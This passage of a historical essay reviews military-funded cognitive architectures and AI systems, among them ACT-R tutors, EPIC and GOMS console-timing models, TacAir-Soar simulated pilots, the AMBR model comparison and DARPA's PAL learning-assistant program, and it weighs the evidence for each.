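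The "R" in ACT-R, added in 1993, stands for "rational". Psychologists can observe behaviour but not the mechanism behind it, and many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. Anderson proposed to narrow the choice by assuming that the mind does each job about as well as its surroundings allow, and then asking which mechanism would do that. The book that introduced ACT-R came with a disc containing the program. Ritter and colleagues credit the book and disc with greatly increasing the number of researchers who used the theory, and the first ACT-R workshop followed in 1994. Within a few years, Anderson's ONR-funded theory had a research community that shared the same software.

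### From theory to tutor

According to ACT, a person first learns a skill as facts, from a textbook or a lesson, but cannot use those facts directly to solve problems. Practice slowly converts them into production rules. The conversion takes effort and produces mistakes, partly because working memory holds little. A good tutor would therefore need to know which rules a student has, which are missing and which are wrong.

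Anderson's group wrote out the rules for programming in LISP, proving theorems in geometry and solving algebra problems, and built a tutor around each set. Each tutor can solve every problem itself, and it compares each of the student's steps with the steps its rules allow. Given 3*x* + 6 = 15, a student who writes 3*x* = 9 has correctly subtracted 6 from both sides. One who writes 3*x* = 21 has added 6 on the right instead, and a tutor that contains this faulty rule can respond to that specific mistake.

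The tutors also recorded every step that large numbers of students took over long periods, and Anderson valued them largely for this data. If people learn in units the size of a production rule, a skill should carry over to a new task to the extent that the two tasks share rules. Anderson tested this with three text editors. Two had very different commands but a similar structure of goals, and people who switched between them kept improving almost as if they had not switched. Whether skills transfer mattered a great deal to the Navy, which spent at least $2 billion a year on simulator training and needed the skills to carry over to real equipment.

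The early evaluations were encouraging. Youngblut (1995) collected them for the Institute for Defense Analyses in *Government-Sponsored Research and Development Efforts in the Area of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. Students who used the LISP tutor scored 43 per cent higher on the final exam than students taught traditionally, a gain of about one standard deviation. The geometry tutor produced a gain of about the same size. That is half the estimated effect of a human tutor, but still large for an educational experiment. Sherlock, an Air Force tutor built by another group, reportedly gave technicians in 20 hours the diagnostic skill of colleagues with four years on the job.

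Youngblut found only a small number of controlled experiments, however, and the developers of the tutors had run several of them. Shute (1991), who had helped to build one such tutor, reviewed four that had been tested in controlled evaluations, including Anderson's for LISP. She concluded that students learned faster and ended up no worse, a weaker claim than that they ended up better. In *Cognitive Tutors*, Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) looked back on ten years of their own tutors and wrote that early evaluations "usually, but not always" showed significant gains. In the best cases they reported, students reached at least the usual standard in a third of the time.

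Stat Lady, a statistics tutor from outside Anderson's group, helped high-aptitude students learn significantly more than a class did, but low-aptitude students learned only about as much as they would have in the classroom. This result should have worried the Navy more than it would a university, because ONR had emphasized remedial teaching of basic skills when it expanded its tutoring research in 1985.

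The tutors' largest trials were in algebra. In *Intelligent Tutoring Goes to School in the Big City*, Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues (1997) compared classes in Pittsburgh's public schools that used their tutor with classes that did not. The classes with the tutor did 15 per cent better on standardised tests and 100 per cent better on tests of real-world problem solving. The tutored classes had also switched to a new curriculum that stressed real-world problems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the software. The problem-solving tests were also closer than the standardised tests to what that curriculum taught.

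Researchers at the RAND Corporation later ran a much larger trial, with more than 17,000 students in about 150 schools. They randomly assigned schools to use Cognitive Tutor Algebra, the commercial course that grew out of this work, or to carry on as before. The course made no significant difference in the first year. In the second, high-school students who took it scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those in the comparison schools. Students of that age normally gain roughly that much in a year, so the course nearly doubled what they learned. The result for middle schools was not statistically significant. Teachers may have needed a year to get used to the course, and Youngblut had already warned that the support they would need was not well understood. The second-year high-school gain was about a fifth of the size of the early ones, but it is a better guide to what happens when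 ordinary schools buy the course.

Schoolchildren benefited most. By 2004 schools across the United States were using the algebra tutor, including the Defense Department's schools for military families. In 1986 ONR had argued that better teaching in schools would give the Navy better recruits. This is plausible, but the benefit would be hard to attribute to spending on training. In military training, the Air Force had taken the lead by 1995. Most of the tutors then intended for practical use taught people to find faults in electronic equipment, and Youngblut judged that these tutors did not show high levels of intelligence.

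### Predicting how long a sailor will take

ONR had a second use for theories of the mind. The Navy wanted to run its ships with smaller crews, which meant more work for each person at a console. If a theory could predict how long people would take to do a task, designers could test a console design before building it. *Operator Centered Design of Ship Systems* (Chipman and Kieras, 2004) made this argument to naval engineers. Chipman managed the research funding that Kieras received.

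David Kieras and David Meyer, at the University of Michigan, had developed an architecture called EPIC for problems of this sort. Like Soar and ACT-R, it runs on production rules, but it also includes separate processors for seeing, hearing and touch, and others to control the eyes, voice and hands. All of them work at the same time. EPIC was the first architecture of its type to include perception and movement. (It has no feet, because nobody had yet used it to model a task that needed them.)

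Psychologists had long known that people slow down when they do two things at once, and many took this as evidence of a bottleneck in central thinking. Kieras and Meyer showed that they could explain the slowdown without one. The eyes can look at only one place at a time, the hands can't type and move a mouse together, and people choose different strategies for combining two tasks. Designers can't remove a limit in the brain, but they can often rearrange a console so that the tasks compete less for the eyes and hands.

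It is hard to predict how quickly operators will work with a machine that does not yet exist, because nobody knows what strategy they will use. Kieras and Meyer therefore calculated two times, one for the fastest strategy the body allows and one for the slowest that is still reasonable. In an invented example, an operator has to deal with ten targets, each of which takes 0.2 seconds to look at, 0.3 to identify and 0.5 to press the right keys for. An operator who finishes each target before looking at the next takes 10 seconds. An operator who looks at and identifies the next target while still pressing keys for the last one takes 5.5 seconds, because only the first half-second of looking and identifying adds to the total. Real operators should fall somewhere in between. A console that allows 12 seconds is safe, one that allows 5 is too fast for anyone, and one that allows 7 will work only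 if operators keep up nearly their top speed.

Kieras and Meyer tried the method on a simplified cockpit task from the Naval Research Laboratory, in which people had to track one target while classifying others. The laboratory had designed the task to study a problem that came up in DARPA's Pilot's Associate: when pilots take over a job from the software, they do worse than expected at first. People's actual times fell between the two predictions, usually nearer the fast one. The model also offered an explanation for the poor start. People who are doing both jobs notice each new target as it appears and keep a mental list, but people who have left the classifying to a computer don't, so they have to catch up when they take over. Kieras and Meyer had fitted the original model to existing data. For a stronger test, they predicted the times for a touch-screen version before modelling any data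 from it, and that prediction held as well.

The most precise success that Chipman and Kieras report came from GOMS, a simpler method that Newell and two colleagues published in 1983. An analyst lists a user's goals and the steps to reach each one, then adds up the time each step takes, by hand if necessary. For a redesigned program that checks factory jobs for risk of injury, the analysis predicted that users would need 40 per cent less time for typical tasks and 46 per cent less to learn the system. The measured savings were 39 and 46 per cent.

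Chipman's favourite story about GOMS concerned Glenn Osga, a Navy researcher who used it to analyse a proposed launch system for the Tomahawk missile. He predicted that operators would take too long to launch. The customer disliked the answer and locked the study in a safe. Years later the finished system failed its acceptance test, and the officer investigating the failure was in the audience when Osga happened to mention the study at a workshop. The story has no dates or figures, and Osga later thought the customer had objected mainly because changing the design by then would have been very expensive. It still illustrates a weakness in ONR's position. The office could pay for a good prediction, but the parts of the Navy that bought the ships and their consoles were not obliged to use it. In 2004 Chipman and Kieras conceded that the Defense Department was not using such models on any significant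 scale.

ONR was less enthusiastic about Soar. It had supported some researchers who used Soar to model people, but Chipman and Kieras called it an AI programming system inspired by psychology and unrealistic as a model of the mind in several important ways. They added that DARPA had paid for most of Soar's development. Bonnie John, one of ONR's Soar researchers, had switched to ACT-R. EPIC's treatment of the eyes and hands was also added to ACT-R, first in an extension in the late 1990s and then in ACT-R itself around 2002.

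### An agent that found sailors their next post

ONR also supported an architecture that did office work. Sailors change posts every few years, and personnel officers called detailers negotiate each move with them. In the late 1990s Stan Franklin, at the University of Memphis, built a program called IDA, for Intelligent Distribution Agent, to handle the detailer's side of these negotiations. IDA exchanged e-mails with a sailor in ordinary English, looked up the sailor's record and the vacant posts in Navy databases, and tried to find a job that suited the sailor and met the Navy's rules.

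Franklin based the design on global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. In this theory, many small, specialised processes run at once and compete for attention. The winner broadcasts its information to all the others, and any process that can use it responds. When IDA was choosing a post for a sailor, one process might propose a job in Norfolk, another might object that the sailor wanted to stay on the west coast, and a third might propose San Diego. If a proposal went long enough without an objection, IDA offered that job.

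A successful IDA would have been useful to the Navy, but it would not have shown that the theory of consciousness was correct, because much of the agent's competence came from the knowledge of Navy policy that programmers had put into it. IDA's successor, LIDA (the "L" stands for "Learning"), can learn to recognise new things, remember events and acquire new procedures. Franklin's group developed it as a general model of the mind rather than for a particular Navy job.

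### What patience bought

Anderson had an ONR contract by 1977, and the Pittsburgh algebra results appeared twenty years later, long after a typical DARPA program would have ended and its manager moved on. Chipman stayed at ONR and could follow the research from a theory of learning to a product in schools. She and her colleagues claimed that ONR was far more willing than other sponsors to wait for results, and to pay for work on computers too expensive for any classroom, since prices would fall, as they did. Other sponsors also helped bring the tutors into schools. The National Science Foundation supported the geometry and algebra tutors, and the Carnegie Corporation paid for the geometry trial in Pittsburgh. The U.S. Army Research Institute published its own edition of the 1995 review by Anderson's group, as work done under an Army contract.

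The Navy was not always as patient with applied work. ONR had paid Kieras for basic research on software that could criticise the structure of a text, and a Navy laboratory then funded him to develop it for AIM, a system to help sailors write training manuals. The program was not ready. For example, it had no information that aircraft have wings, so after a passage about the F-14 it would flag "the wing" as a new subject. Chipman had hoped that regular upgrades to AIM would turn such research into something useful, but managers decided to limit all projects of that kind to three years. They declared AIM finished and released it as what Chipman called "little more than a fancy word processing system", although its users liked it.

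Some important problems went to other sponsors or had to wait. Conversation is central to human tutoring, but in 1993 computer tutors were still designed to avoid it because no program could understand students well enough. ONR studied how human tutors talk and, citing its limited resources, relied on DARPA to solve speech recognition. In 2004 the architectures could not model the three-dimensional reasoning of a submarine's attack officer, and work on stress and fatigue had barely begun. Chipman's preference for proposals that fitted her existing projects probably helped ACT-R mature, but it must also have disadvantaged researchers whose ideas did not fit.

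The aim eventually changed. *Hybrid Neurocognitive Architectures for Human Systems Design*, a page on ONR's website in 2016, lists tutors and console design as the achievements of more than 20 years of investment, but describes a future of autonomous systems that can reason about an adversary and keep sailors out of danger. In 2004 hardly anyone was using ONR's psychological models to control such systems, though a few researchers had used them to play a trainee's teammates. Chipman and Kieras thought playing a teammate was much easier for an artificial expert than making real decisions, because trainers know the right answers and can check its behaviour before anyone relies on it.

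## How well did simulated people built on these architectures perform?

By the 1990s the US armed services were planning exercises too large to fill with real people. DARPA had been linking simulators over networks since 1983. SIMNET, which it built with the Army, put up to 1,000 tanks and other vehicles on one virtual battlefield, some crewed by people and others controlled by software. DARPA then wanted an exercise with every service and about 50,000 vehicles, aircraft, ships and soldiers. It could afford roughly 1,000 human participants, so computers would have to control the other 49,000.

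SIMNET's software could drive tanks in formation from one point to another and engage an enemy, but it could not take up a sensible defensive position on a hill. It contained no information about where an attack might come from, how the tanks could cover one another or how to hide behind the terrain. A human controller had to make these decisions, often for many vehicles at once. Controllers took about six months to train, and a fast-moving battle could overwhelm even a good one.

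Military users also complained about realism. *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a report by a National Research Council panel that had heard from many of them, concluded that computer-generated forces should be harder to predict, so that trainees could not win by learning the software's patterns. The forces should also differ from one another as people do and adapt to what the other side was doing.

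A simulated pilot only had to behave enough like a person that everyone else in the exercise would treat it as one, which didn't require a complete artificial mind. It needed very little language, because opposing pilots rarely talk to each other and pilots on the same side talk about the mission.

### From research contracts to simulated pilots

DARPA had supported Soar almost from the start, and in the 1990s its money increasingly went to using the architecture to simulate people. Laird, by then at the University of Michigan, and Rosenbloom, at the University of Southern California, began work in 1992 on a simulated pilot called TacAir-Soar.

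The first results appeared in a report by Jones, Tambe and colleagues (1993), *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators*. Its cover sheet lists DARPA as the sponsor, along with two contracts from 1991. One has an ONR number, but this does not show that ONR paid, because DARPA often issued its contracts through the services' offices. The agents were for simulators that trained Navy pilots in tactics. Jones and colleagues wanted them to plan, react in real time, cope with unexpected situations, show human limitations and learn from experience.

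DARPA soon set up a program called Intelligent Forces to replace SIMNET's semi-automated vehicles with fully automated ones. This made the Soar researchers' job much bigger. They now had to supply simulated pilots for every kind of military aircraft, from fighters to helicopters, in time for an exercise planned for 1997.

The simulation removed some of the hardest parts of flying. TacAir-Soar received its altitude as a number, such as 10,000 feet, instead of reading it from a dial. In the mid-1990s each simulated pilot received about fifty such readings on its own aircraft and the mission, and up to thirteen more on each aircraft it could see or detect by radar. The pilot could issue 26 types of command, such as changing heading or firing a missile. The interface hid anything a real pilot could not have perceived and blocked turns too violent for a human body. Unlike DARPA's land vehicle,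 TacAir-Soar's pilots never had to find anything in a camera image. The researchers considered this an advantage because they could work on decisions and on combining abilities without first solving vision.

### One intercept

In the simplest scenario that Jones and colleagues built in 1993, a simulated fighter protecting a ship detects a hostile aircraft on radar. The aircraft holds a steady course and does not shoot back. The fighter carries long-, medium- and short-range missiles, and has to plan as if each one will miss.

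The radar contact appears in working memory and matches a rule that proposes an intercept. Soar selects that operator, but no rule can carry out an intercept in one step, so Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate. Rules there propose using a weapon, which also takes more than one step. In further substates, Soar chooses the long-range missile, determines that the contact is still out of range and proposes moving within missile range. In the deepest substate, a rule sends the aircraft a new heading.

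All these goals stay active at once, sometimes as many as twelve, and Soar keeps checking the rules for each. If a downdraught pushes the aircraft below its altitude, a low-level rule makes the simulated pilot pull back on the stick while the intercept continues. If the bogey does something that calls for different tactics, a higher-level rule changes the goal, and new manoeuvres follow.

To fire its short-range missile, the fighter needs to end up behind the bogey, so it has to approach with enough space to one side to turn around. Jones and colleagues call this space lateral separation. In an invented example, a fighter flying at 250 metres a second and turning with a sideways acceleration of four times gravity has a turning radius of about 1.6 kilometres. If it passes the oncoming bogey with 3.2 kilometres between their paths, a half-turn will put it on the bogey's line of flight, heading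 the same way. At half that distance, it would overshoot that line.

A simpler program could have a rule to move a fixed distance to one side at this stage, but the Soar agent's rules contained the reason for the manoeuvre. So if the agent missed its chance to fire the medium-range missile, it could get back on course for the short-range one. Programmers could also give the aircraft a better radar by changing only what the agent knew about radar, and its tactics would adjust.

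Jones and colleagues argued that an ordinary expert system would fail in simulated air combat because it could not pursue several changing goals and also react quickly. This was plausible, especially after the Pilot's Associate, but they did not build one for comparison. Their own agent could still only partly handle an opposing aircraft that fought back.

### The exercises of 1994 and 1997

TacAir-Soar soon fought human pilots in small engagements at a naval air station in Virginia, though the organisers limited the manoeuvres the humans could use. The commander of Topgun, the Navy's fighter weapons school, saw one demonstration and asked for the system immediately.

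In November 1994 the agents joined a four-day exercise with about 2,000 simulated and real participants at 19 sites in the United States and Europe. They flew missions on all four days and shot down some human pilots. But the agents were less prepared than the demonstrations had suggested. Surface-to-air missile batteries unknown to their programmers shot some of them down, and human pilots, now free to fly as they liked, did things the programmers had not expected.

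The main test came in October 1997, when the Synthetic Theater of War exercise ran for 48 continuous hours. TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in it, as Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*. By then the system had more than 5,200 rules and could carry out most US military missions for such aircraft. It was scheduled to fly 722 flights, or one every four minutes. More than 95 per cent of them flew, with up to 102 simulated pilots in the air at once.

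The simulated pilots were much closer to a working system than anything DARPA had obtained from its generic expert system. They followed complicated plans, talked to one another and to human controllers, and accepted new orders in flight, all within one program. They did this with about a sixth of the 30,000 rules that DARPA had once thought it would need. Jones and colleagues described the innovation as mainly scale and integration, which seems fair.

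The headline figure is weak evidence of how well the pilots fought. Up to 36 scheduled flights did not take place, and those that did could still include poor decisions. No rival system flew the same missions, so the exercise could not show whether Soar suited the job better than another architecture or a large program written only for air combat.

The exercise also had limited training value. TacAir-Soar's designers had built it for very large battles in which every participant was synthetic, which give human pilots no practice. The exercise could show that the software worked at scale, but it couldn't provide evidence that anyone had learned to fight better.

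### Why the team switched off learning

The TacAir-Soar team had switched off chunking, Soar's mechanism for turning the result of solving a subproblem into a new rule, by the time the system flew in 1997. Chunking made the simulated pilots only about 10 per cent faster, and the team saw little benefit in it for a system that was supposed to behave like an expert from the start.

One would expect a small gain in speed, given how the pilots worked. In the baseball example, chunking saved Soar a slow search through its memories for a reason to prefer one pitch. TacAir-Soar rarely had to search like that. Its substates mostly divided a known procedure into smaller steps, and many of those steps depended on readings that changed from moment to moment, so a remembered heading was of little use once the bogey had moved.

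Chunking was also poorly suited to discovering tactics. It mainly let Soar do faster what it could already work out, and the programmers had written the tactics by hand after interviewing former pilots and radar officers. An agent that learned from its own mistakes would have needed another way to identify them. It would also have made many mistakes before improving, and the services wanted simulated enemy pilots that were competent from the start of an exercise.

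Learning would have caused practical difficulties too. The developers linked the rules to the doctrine, documents and interviews behind them, so that a military expert could check the source of a behaviour. A rule that Soar learned during an exercise would have had no such source. Organisers also like to be able to repeat a scenario, which is harder if the simulated enemy has changed since the last run. These difficulties would have made the team's decision hard to reverse, whether or not they led to it.

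The decision was reasonable for the job, but it left most of the work to programmers. If they had written TacAir-Soar's 5,200 rules at the same rate as MYCIN's, the work would have taken about 220 person-years. Thirteen people signed the project's 1995 report, so they must have worked several times faster than MYCIN's builders, although the amount in each rule may differ greatly between the two systems. Either way, writing rules remained a bottleneck for Soar, as it had been for expert systems.

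The 1997 exercise was therefore a good test of one half of Soar's claim to generality. It showed that the same fixed decision cycle used for small laboratory problems could run a very large body of expert knowledge in real time. It did not test whether the system could acquire such knowledge for itself, which was the other half of the claim.

### Soar Technology and the Air Force

Members of the project founded a company, Soar Technology, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to get TacAir-Soar and its helicopter counterpart into military use. The first customer was the Air Force Research Laboratory's training division in Mesa, Arizona. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, describes the handover. Nielsen was the company's president, Smoot managed the work at Mesa for Lockheed Martin, and Dennison had worked on it for Air Force headquarters.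 All three had a stake in its success, but they are fairly candid about what went wrong.

In RoadRunner, a week-long exercise in July 1998, TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 missions alongside pilots in simulators. The pilots were practising for Red Flag, a large exercise with real aircraft. Humans flew only four of the F-16s in the attacking formations. TacAir-Soar flew others, which bombed airfields and attacked air defences. Its agents had not worked so closely with human pilots on their own side before.

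For the first two days, the simulated aircraft shot down more enemies than the trainees did. Although this made the software look good, it hurt the mission, because aircraft that should have been destroying air defences were chasing enemy fighters instead. If the defences survived, their fire was likely to wipe out the bombers that followed. By the third day the trainees were scoring about as well as TacAir-Soar. By the end of the week they were protecting the simulated aircraft well enough that the aircraft almost always reached their targets.

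This is better evidence of training value than anything from 1997. The trainees improved at the job they were practising, and the simulated pilots gave them something to protect. But no comparison group trained without TacAir-Soar, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulators.

Nielsen and colleagues also offer evidence that the agents were hard to tell from people. One trainee lost sight of his leader, joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and flew beside it for some distance until a controller corrected him. This shows that the simulated aircraft flew plausibly, but the trainee saw only the outside of a computer-drawn jet in the middle of a battle and had no reason to wonder who was flying it. The detailed displays at Mesa showed jerky corrections in flight that less careful viewers had missed.

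At Coyote, a demonstration for officials and companies later in 1998, human pilots and controllers gave TacAir-Soar spoken orders. It recognised only a fixed vocabulary, but military radio calls are already standardised. A new pilot could lead a simulated wingman into combat after five minutes' instruction. The first pilot to try was careless with his wording, and the wingman flew out of sight. When he ordered it to turn back, it asked him for an authentication code, as the rules for unfamiliar orders required, and held its course until he gave one.

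Money was short throughout. The Air Force had followed the work since 1993 but began a serious effort to adopt it only in 1997. DARPA, the Mesa laboratory and Air Force headquarters shared the cost. Dennison advised others to find good technologists and "sprinkle with just enough money to get by". The laboratory held another two-week exercise in early 1999, in which TacAir-Soar also played enemy pilots, and its staff hoped to hold one every two months.

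### The 1998 panel's verdict

The National Research Council's panel was studying how the military should obtain better simulated people. To show how much it was asking for, it described an Army lieutenant preparing sixteen soldiers and four tanks for a hurried defence. The lieutenant has to study the ground, guess the enemy's route, worry that friendly helicopters might fire on the platoon, and decide when to retreat. The panel wrote that no known method could come close to reproducing all of this, and that the example covered only a fraction of the decisions in a battle.

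The National Research Council's main criticism was that the models then in use had very little quality control and most had never had a rigorous quantitative test. Developers usually asked military experts whether a model was good enough. The panel wanted developers to compare the model's behaviour with measurements of people, and to bring in specialists who had not helped build it. It also wanted any model that learned from exercises to have a record of its past engagements, which would have been an additional burden for a version of TacAir-Soar that learned.

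TacAir-Soar's developers relied mostly on the kind of evidence that the panel considered insufficient. They could trace the rules to their sources, inspect the agents' decisions during a run and ask experts for their opinions. They did not report a systematic comparison between TacAir-Soar's choices and those of human pilots given the same missions. Such a comparison would have been difficult. The panel acknowledged that nobody had good procedures for validating models this complex, and it listed collecting data on human performance as its first priority.

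The panel did not think any single architecture could meet all the military's needs, then or probably later, and it advised the services not to commit to one. It cited the Soar pilots as an example of what sustained funding, specific goals and a large team could produce, but said it was not necessarily recommending further funding for them. It also saw a benefit in staying with an architecture for a long time, because later applications could reuse tools and knowledge from earlier ones.

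ACT-R's record was almost the reverse of TacAir-Soar's. According to *Integrative Architectures for Modeling the Individual Combatant*, the chapter of the panel's report that reviewed eleven candidate architectures, researchers had tested ACT-R extensively against human data, but mostly on small problems and memory tasks. The panel knew of no ACT-R model that could interact with a simulation written by anyone but the model's own builders. The panel did not always apply its own standards. It stated that ACT-R's tutors reliably raised mathematics SAT scores by one standard deviation, about five times the gain that the RAND trial later measured in high schools.

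### Four models of an air traffic controller

The Air Force responded to the panel with something like a competition, the Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project. Several teams modelled the same task, and an outside organisation compared their models with people. *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures* (Gluck, Pew and Young, 2005) describes the plan. ONR had planned a similar comparison for a set of learning models in the 1990s, but the money ran out before it took place.

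The Air Force Research Laboratory paid for most of AMBR, with contributions from ONR and the Defense Department's modelling office. BBN Technologies, a research company, designed the experiments and collected the human data. Four teams took part:

- **CHI Systems** used COGNET, in which tasks compete for attention like demons shrieking at different volumes, and the loudest one runs.
- **Soar Technology and George Mason University** used EPIC-Soar, which joined Soar's reasoning to the eyes and hands of Kieras's EPIC.
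- **Carnegie Mellon** used ACT-R, with money from ONR.
- **An Air Force laboratory team** used an architecture called D-COG and paid its own way.

The task was a much simplified version of air traffic control. Aircraft flew only north, south, east or west and could not collide. The controller had to accept each aircraft before it entered the central airspace, welcome it, and hand it over to a neighbouring controller before it left. Each of these steps took several mouse clicks. An aircraft that reached a border too soon turned red and went into a holding pattern, which earned the controller 50 penalty points, plus 10 for every minute it stayed there. Failing to welcome an aircraft added only one point a minute, so a busy controller did well to leave welcoming until later.

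BBN tested 16 people at three levels of difficulty and with two displays. One display gave all its information in text messages. The other also coloured the aircraft that needed attention, so people had much less need to search the messages or remember what they had already done.

The Soar team explained its approach in a report by Rosbe, Chong and Kieras (2001), *Modeling with Perceptual and Memory Constraints*. The Air Force had said that it would judge the models partly on psychological plausibility, so the team gave its model an eye that could see detail only where it was looking and a memory that faded without rehearsal. The team did not aim directly for a good score, but hoped that getting the details right would lead to human-like performance. Where psychology offered no theory or data, the team had to extrapolate or guess. It correctly suspected early on that hand movements took people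 about the same time in every condition, so the differences between conditions had to come from what people saw, remembered and decided.

TacAir-Soar's developers had made almost the opposite choice. They needed competent simulated pilots and gave them readings directly, without simulating how a pilot's eyes would find them. The same architecture could serve both purposes, but success at one is little evidence of success at the other.

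*The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) reported the first results, in which all four models approximated the trends and averages in the human data. With the text display, people and models both performed worse, reacted more slowly and had higher effort ratings, especially when traffic was heavy. Lebiere's *A Theory-Based Model of Cognitive Workload and Its Applications* reported that ACT-R's predictions of mental effort were also sensitive to differences between individuals.

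This agreement is less impressive because the modellers had the human data while building their models. Four quite different designs also reproduced the same pattern, so researchers could not tell from it which of them, if any, worked as people do. *Cross-Validation of Indicators of Cognitive Workload* (Marshall and Bartels, 2005) summarises further objections from an expert panel. People had rated their effort only at the end of each session, when they might have forgotten the worst moments. Nobody had recorded their eye movements, so it was impossible to tell whether they were using the same strategies as the models.

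Marshall and Bartels, who worked for an eye-tracking company, repeated the human part of the experiment with eye trackers. Performance was similar, but how people looked at the screen depended on the display and the amount of traffic. They also compared people's own ratings of their effort with ACT-R's predictions and with a measure based on pupil size. The three seemed to capture different aspects of mental effort, so a model could match the ratings and still be wrong about how hard people were working at a given moment.

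The next experiment tested learning, which the 1997 pilots did not use. Aircraft now also requested altitude changes, and the controller had to learn by trial and error which to accept. The right answer depended on the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the turbulence. Each had two possible values, making eight combinations. For some people, a single property determined the right answer. Others had to learn a rule with exceptions, and the rest had to memorise the combinations because there was no rule.

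BBN ran the experiment with 90 people, ten in each of nine conditions that combined the three kinds of category with three workloads. Each person completed eight ten-minute sessions, each with 16 altitude requests. The Soar team combined its existing controller with a model of concept learning that other researchers had written in Soar. This was the kind of reuse the National Research Council's panel had hoped a stable architecture would allow.

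Gluck and Pew, in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, expected a fairly good fit because the modellers again received the learning data while they worked. The organisers therefore added a transfer test, and this time withheld the human results until the modellers had made their predictions. This test is much harder to pass by adjusting a model after the fact, because there is no particular reason to expect a model tuned to reproduce a learning curve to get the next task right.

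Gluck, Pew and Young concluded that AMBR had challenged the architectures and directly improved them, and they did not treat it as a contest with a winner. They were judging their own project, but teams did have to add abilities, such as category learning, that some of the architectures had lacked. The organisers also wrote that every available architecture had shortcomings and that none was as easy to use as they would like.

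AMBR met several of the panel's demands that the 1997 exercise had not. It compared models with measurements of people, put an outside organisation in charge of the comparison and released the task and data for others to use. But AMBR used a simplified task that people could learn in about an hour, while TacAir-Soar had handled a simulated air war. Judgements of how closely TacAir-Soar resembled human pilots had relied largely on expert opinion. The National Academies later recommended that the government fund more large comparisons lasting several years, and cited AMBR as a precedent.

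## Why did DARPA return to integrated intelligence in 2002, and did its learning assistant work?

The simulated pilots of 1997 flew with learning switched off, using knowledge that programmers had written by hand. In 2002 DARPA started an initiative on the principle that software should acquire much of its knowledge while people used it. DARPA also returned to building whole systems. In *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) recount that after the Pilot's Associate, DARPA pulled back from grand designs and paid for separate work on planning, speech, vision and other areas. All three worked on the new initiative, and DARPA supported their article.

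### The case for cognitive systems

DARPA revived its old computing office, IPTO, under Ron Brachman, a specialist in how computers represent knowledge. Brachman and his deputy, Zachary Lemnios, explained the plan to fellow computer scientists in *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision* (2002). They argued that the field's own success had created a problem, because chips and storage had become so cheap that engineers built systems too large for anyone to understand. Most of a system's lifetime cost now came after it was built, every extra component gave intruders another way in, and users needed more and more training.

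Their remedy was to have computers do some of their own maintenance. They used "cognitive system" to mean one that would learn from experience and advice, explain what it was doing and why, diagnose its failures, and reconfigure itself. Brachman (2002) gave a speech on the subject titled *Systems That Know What They're Doing*.

Little of this was specifically military, and the article mentioned a "commander's associate" as just one example. DARPA made the military case elsewhere. *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, a DARPA web page about the initiative's main program, pointed out that a command center needed hundreds of staff to support a few decision-makers. If software took over enough of the staff's work, headquarters could be smaller, more mobile and less vulnerable. *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2008), a DARPA budget request to Congress, added that the services were losing people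 while those who remained had more and more work, partly because they had to look after the computers.

Brachman and Lemnios admitted that many of their goals were familiar, but they thought the time was right. Computers would soon match the processing power of animal and perhaps human brains, neuroscience had produced new models of how the brain works, and AI was already used in space missions, speech recognition and data mining. Robert Kahn had made a similar argument in 1983 that several advances were converging. The hardware then arrived early, but expert systems still fell short, so the promise of faster machines was a weak reason to expect a different result. Machine learning's practical record was a better reason, because the field had far less to show in 1983.

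### Three kinds of process

IPTO had a reference design for the systems it wanted. DARPA's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2005), an earlier budget request, describes three kinds of process:

- **Reactive** processes respond quickly and directly to something familiar.
- **Deliberative** processes do what people usually call thinking, such as making a plan.
- **Reflective** processes let the system step back and evaluate its surroundings and its own abilities before it decides what to do next.

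Suppose an office assistant receives an e-mail asking to move a meeting. A reactive process identifies the request and flags it. A deliberative process checks the calendars and works out which other appointments would have to move. A reflective process detects that the user has rejected the last four meeting times the assistant proposed, and looks for the reason.

The design also had a short-term memory, a long-term memory, and channels for perception and action. It had no separate learning component, because IPTO wanted every part to learn. Soar already had rough counterparts to all three kinds of process. A rule that fires as soon as it matches is reactive, a search through a substate is deliberative, and an impasse is a limited form of reflection, since Soar has detected that it lacks the knowledge to continue.

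But IPTO did not prescribe Soar or any other architecture. Brachman, Gunning and Burke call the design a simplified view, and program managers used it mainly to check that a team had thought about how its components would share knowledge. Contractors could choose how to do that. Their results are therefore evidence about learning assistants in general, but little evidence about whether Soar or ACT-R had the right design.

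### Two teams and three tiers

The main program was the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL). DARPA wanted an assistant for office work that would keep learning for months or years and retain what it knew through breakdowns and complete shutdowns. Boing Boing's *DARPA's magic PDA* (2002) quoted this specification and judged it silly, though less creepy than the Pentagon's data-mining plans of the time.

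In July 2003 DARPA (2003) announced $22 million for the first phase of a project at SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, and $7 million for one at Carnegie Mellon. SRI called its assistant CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, after a Latin word for a soldier's servant. Carnegie Mellon's RADAR, short for Reflective Agents with Distributed Adaptive Reasoning, was meant to help busy managers with e-mail, meetings, office space, websites and reports.

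SRI's web page *Artificial intelligence* puts the whole PAL program at $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, counts more than 400 researchers on CALO alone, and RADAR had more than 100 contributors. The totals may differ because people came and went. By either count, PAL was far larger than the thirteen-person team that signed the 1995 report on the simulated pilots.

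Each project had three tiers. In the first, researchers worked on separate problems such as learning, perception and dialogue, mostly at universities. Many tried to combine logic with probability, so that a program could use a rule like "people on the same project attend the same meetings" without treating it as always true. In the second, engineers chose the best of these techniques and built them into one assistant. In the third, they adapted the assistant for military commanders.

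The second tier had a problem much like the one that had at first defeated the Pilot's Associate. If one component learns that a message is urgent and another learns that its sender can wait, the assistant has to reconcile the two conclusions. Brachman, Gunning and Burke argue that ordinary software integration, which makes sure messages pass correctly between components, does not address such conflicts. The components' conclusions also have to be consistent. CALO's designers included a "probabilistic consistency engine" among the parts meant to integrate the learners' conclusions.

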